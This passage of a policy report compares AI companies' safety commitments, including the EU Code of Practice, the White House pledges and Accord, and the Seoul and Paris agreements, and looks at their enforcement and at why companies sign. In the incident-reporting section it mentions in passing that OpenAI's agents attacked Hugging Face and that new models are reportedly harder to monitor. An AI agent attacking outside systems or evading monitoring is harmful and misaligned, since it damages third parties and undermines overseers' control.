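| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Meta, Nvidia, Chinese developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, document models, respect copyright | The EU's AI Office can demand information and test models | Fines under the AI Act |
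| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | None announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | About 10 | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Disclose known risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down | Independent experts, "where appropriate" | None announced |
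| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Reportedly at least 5 | Meta and xAI not named | Test dangerous capabilities rigorously, keep people responsible for grave decisions | None | None |

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the first seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* reported.

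Some of these companies may have promised very little. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. Those promises required nothing of a company that never built such a model. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed any, so the pledges may technically still stand.

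The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Zhipu AI was among the signatories, and Seoul is the only agreement in the table with Chinese members. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government.

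The Dutch government listed nine governments and nine companies as Paris signatories, while Stanciuc lists six governments and ten companies. Besides the duties on developers described earlier, the signatories agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French government's announcement contained no timetable for carrying out the promises.

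It is unclear who signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC list that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, but WSOC-TV says only that representatives of four companies were present. One principle calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another would keep people responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care or freedom. The document is not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), so it would be hard to say what counted as a breach.

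### What the European code offers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

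Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a framework for managing severe risks, assess each model against it before release, and monitor the model afterwards. It must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the whole system works. The developer must give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

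The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, its developer has five days to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The five days begin when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report. OpenAI identified its agents a week after they attacked Hugging Face, so it could have reported almost two weeks after the attack and still met such a deadline.

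Signing gives a developer an easier way to prove that it obeys the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect smaller fines.

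Suppose that a developer must spend €20 million a year on the precautions the AI Act requires, and that proving it has taken them costs €3 million if it signs the Code and €9 million if it doesn't. The developer gains by signing as long as the Code's methods cost less than €6 million more than the methods it would have chosen itself. A purely voluntary regime would have to give it a reason to spend the whole €20 million. Because the Act already requires the precautions, the Code can attract members with a fairly small reward.

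The reward seems to have been enough for most large developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Commission's AI code. About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, not counting xAI, but still included all the large developers that signed at the start. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

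### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to Newswav, it claimed that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, also argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If he was right, following the Code would have cost Meta much more than complying with the Act in its own way, and the €6 million saving in the example would not have covered the difference.

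Meta may have had other reasons for refusing to sign. It published its main models openly at the time, which makes their use harder to monitor, but Mistral does the same and signed the whole Code. Google also had concerns about innovation but signed. According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so Meta's refusal was at least unlikely to cause it trouble in Washington.

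Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the law. If it explains its measures by comparing them with the Code's, as the Commission suggests, it will have to study the Code closely anyway.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, on 31 July 2025. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Commercial caution may also have played a part, since a developer that describes how it gathers training data may help authors and publishers to sue it. The safety chapter was probably cheaper for xAI, which had already published a draft framework for managing risks.

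The Code's separate chapters let the EU bring xAI into the safety rules without first settling an argument about copyright. They also let a company choose the promises that suit it. xAI still has to meet the other legal duties, but it cannot use the Code's easier way of proving that it meets them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European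 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered the security of developers' models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

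Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, says supervision before August was very cooperative. The second set of requests suggests that companies willing to talk to the AI Office could avoid some formal demands. It is unclear whether signing the Code had the same effect, because the Commission has not said how many of those companies had signed it.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU and what each company had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies faced these questions even though they had signed the Code. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer under these powers, and the promise of gentler treatment for signatories remained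 largely untested.

The AI Office has also used meetings with signatories to settle what the Code means. In July 2026, it addressed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept a danger because other companies' models already pose it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that developers may use them only in exceptional circumstances and must meet a strict standard of evidence. This could limit the chain reaction described earlier, in which one careless developer leads others to weaken their safeguards.

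The biggest remaining weakness is verification. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would save €200 million by secretly skipping a required precaution. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so the developer gains by cheating unless it sees more than about a 13% chance of paying the full amount. A regulator that relies on the developer's own reports may struggle to convince it that the chance is that high.

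### The deadlines for the White House Accord

The White House Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises that an internal team will make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently, and a board committee will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

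President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had refused the European Code, called the Accord a start.

On 3 December 2026, American officials and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for the controls. The White House said the companies also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date (quoted in CNA, 2026).

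These deadlines leave most of the Accord's substance undecided. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The published terms don't specify what the minimum standards must contain, what an auditor may see, or whether the public will learn the results. The auditor can also be in place a month before the standards it is supposed to check. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

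The Accord probably adds little for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four had accepted the European Code's safety chapter, which already required them to assign responsibility for monitoring risks, checking controls and overseeing the work. The Accord could change more at Meta and Nvidia, which had not accepted that chapter.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the eight White House pledges of 2023. They turned the pledges into a detailed scoring guide and gave each company points for behaviour it had disclosed publicly.

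The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised behaviour, so a company with strong but undisclosed security would also score zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, so the 17% may reflect secrecy as well as neglect. A score can also be too high, because a company can publish an impressive policy and ignore it.

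The scores also do not measure the pledges' effect, because the study has no comparable group of companies that stayed out. Some low-scoring companies may have built few or no models of the kind the pledges covered.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and three colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

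Most of the 12 companies did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or say what capabilities would make them pause development. The Seoul signatories had promised to set limits and stop if they could not stay within them, but without a clear limit, an outsider can't tell when a company should have stopped. However, the study's criteria went well beyond the Seoul text, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company kept 35% of its promises.

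Promises with deadlines are easier to judge. At least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a framework that the study could score, although the deadline was February 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would finish it within three months, but took about six.

In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which included being open about how it tested its models. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments set no deadline for such a report.

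Scores based on documents can also miss changes in conduct that break no written promise. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute told members of Parliament that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to the Greek news site Reporter. No other safety body outside the United States had received the model either. None of the agreements in the table appears to entitle the British institute to such access, so Anthropic could withhold the model and still score well.

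### Why companies joined

The next table shows which agreements each of ten developers has signed. A "no" does not always mean a refusal, since some of these companies may not have been invited.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul | EU Code | Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported |
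| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reported |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Reported |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Reported |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not named |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | Not named |

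Most of the agreements require little, which is a large part of why most American developers signed most of them. Even the European safety chapter was close to what companies already claimed to do. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues compared a late draft of the chapter with companies' public documents and found similar practices or promises at five or more companies for most of its measures. But the burden of complying can't explain why Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, which largely lets companies continue their existing practices.

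Legal advantage can explain participation only in the European Code, because none of the other agreements offers any. It could explain why some companies signed the whole Code, and why xAI signed only the safety chapter, if that was the only chapter whose benefits outweighed the burden of complying. Meta could have had the same advantage but declined to sign, so the advantage was not enough to persuade every company.

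Political pressure fits the behaviour of Meta and xAI better. Both signed the Accord at the White House but stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later, although the two texts overlap on outside evaluation and internal oversight. A company that depends on the American government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a president in person. Yet several American companies signed the European Code while their government was criticising it. The same companies may have hoped that voluntary promises would make stricter laws less likely. Their signatures are consistent with either that hope or a sincere wish to cooperate.

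OpenAI and Anthropic have signed everything, and their leaders have spoken of the dangers more urgently than Zuckerberg has. This fits the idea that companies join because they fear the risk. Both companies also had damaging incidents in 2026, which gave them more reason to repair their reputations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they had signed the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the European Code before those incidents. They might have signed these to look responsible to customers and recruits, because they were worried, or both.

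The available evidence is not enough to tell these motives apart. There are only a few frontier developers, most of their promises required little sacrifice, and a company that fears the technology has much the same reasons to sign as one that wants to look careful. A promise that required more sacrifice would be better evidence of motive. If the EU fines a signatory or orders it to withdraw a model, the company will have to decide whether to stay in a code it can leave at any time.
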